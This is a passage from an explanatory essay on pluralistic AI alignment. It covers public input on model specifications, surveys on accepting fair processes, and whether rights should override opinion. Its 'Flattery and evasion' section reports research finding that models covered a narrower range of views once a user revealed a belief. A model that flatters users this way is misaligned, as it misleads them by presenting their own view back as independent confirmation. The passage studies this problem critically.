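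Anthropic thus handled disagreement mainly by leaving out divisive statements. Klingefjord and colleagues complain that what remains can be too vague to guide a model, citing "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". A model trained on such a list still has to answer questions about abortion, and its answers will depend on how it interprets the vague principles and on the rest of its training.

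For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked for public input on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

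The 80% figure may overstate support for the document, as OpenAI acknowledges, because GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from human preferences and could have matched people's rankings for that reason. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and participants had to be able to read English.

Researchers and models then looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to participants' views, focusing on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI made the final decisions in an internal review, adopting some proposals, postponing others and rejecting the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. One reasonable argument for such a review is that people who judge one response at a time can't see the effects of giving it to millions of users, such as large-scale political manipulation. But participants never voted on the final changes, so their rankings were only advice to the company.

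OpenAI says no single default will satisfy everyone where values differ deeply, and suggests future work could define several. Its later article, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says the company is still investing in collective alignment as a way to get public feedback. Several defaults would reduce the need for compromise on matters that affect only the user, but OpenAI would still have to decide which defaults to offer and what to prohibit in all of them.

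### Accepting a process that reaches the opposite answer

If people would accept the outcome of a fair process even when they disagree with it, developers could seek agreement on the process instead of on each moral question. There is some evidence that many people would. In an online survey, about 1,000 Americans, who weren't nationally representative, considered seven ways of settling moral disagreements, including democracy, a debate between well-intentioned experts and very long reflection. About 20% of them strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

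Survey participants imagined a future society of extremely intelligent, well-meaning people in which each of seven processes led to the opposite of the participant's own view on abortion. On average, participants still agreed that six of the seven would produce good social policy. The exception was doing what their friends and family agree with.

This is only mild evidence. Survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, and accepting defeat is easier in an imaginary society than when using a company's chatbot. Most respondents also expected the processes to move closer to their own views, which partly explains why they liked the processes. Even with an average above the midpoint, a substantial minority could still reject the outcome.

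A later survey of 1,000 Americans asked directly about powerful AI systems. Letting the company choose an AI system's instructions was the least popular option. Telling the system to consider many possible outcomes and choose the best one for society was among the most popular. But people can support that instruction and still disagree about what is best for society, so its popularity doesn't show that they would accept the same behaviour.

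### Flattery and evasion

Critics of pluralism worry that a model will tell people what they want to hear. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) broke people's answers to open questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims models covered. When a user revealed a belief, the models systematically covered a narrower range of views, even though users who already have an opinion might benefit most from hearing others.

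Steering makes flattery even easier. If a user asks what Catholics think about assisted dying, a Catholic answer is informative. But if the user only mentions being Catholic and the model presents that answer as its own conclusion, the user may take it as independent confirmation. A model can reduce this risk by stating whose perspective it is giving and changing perspective only when the user asks.

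The opposite worry is that a model will avoid taking any position. Neuman warns that training may reward a restrained style that acknowledges everyone, offends nobody and recommends compromise, which can hide that people hold incompatible views. An Overton response should do better, because it has to state each view clearly enough for its supporters to recognise it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with an earlier measure of political slant and found that models which covered more views tended to seem more slanted (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). With only seven models, this could easily be due to chance. But a model could still score high on neutrality and low on coverage, since a vague centrist answer can look neutral without representing anybody's view.

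### Whether rights should override opinion

A more basic objection is that a model should do what is right, whatever people think. Neuman notes that strong public support for a discriminatory policy wouldn't make it just. People's preferences can also rest on false information, or reflect what they have learned to put up with under oppression. On this view, surveys are evidence about what to do but not the final standard, and a model that rejects a popular prejudice isn't misaligned.

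None of the methods above solves this problem on its own. Overton pluralism would present the discriminatory policy as one reasonable view if enough people supported it. A jury could vote for it, as Freedman's simulated juries voted to punish witches. Protecting the worst-served group would often block the policy, but only if the people it harms count as a separate group and the developer measures that harm.

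One remedy is to fix certain rights first and allow pluralism only within them, but people disagree about which rights exist and what they require. Under such limits, a model could describe several views of assisted dying while refusing to help anyone pressure a disabled relative into it. But some opponents of assisted dying appeal to a right to life that nobody can give up, and some supporters appeal to a right to decide how to die. If a developer makes either right a fixed limit, it settles the question for all its users. If it includes neither, it treats both as opinions to be weighed, which each side may reject.
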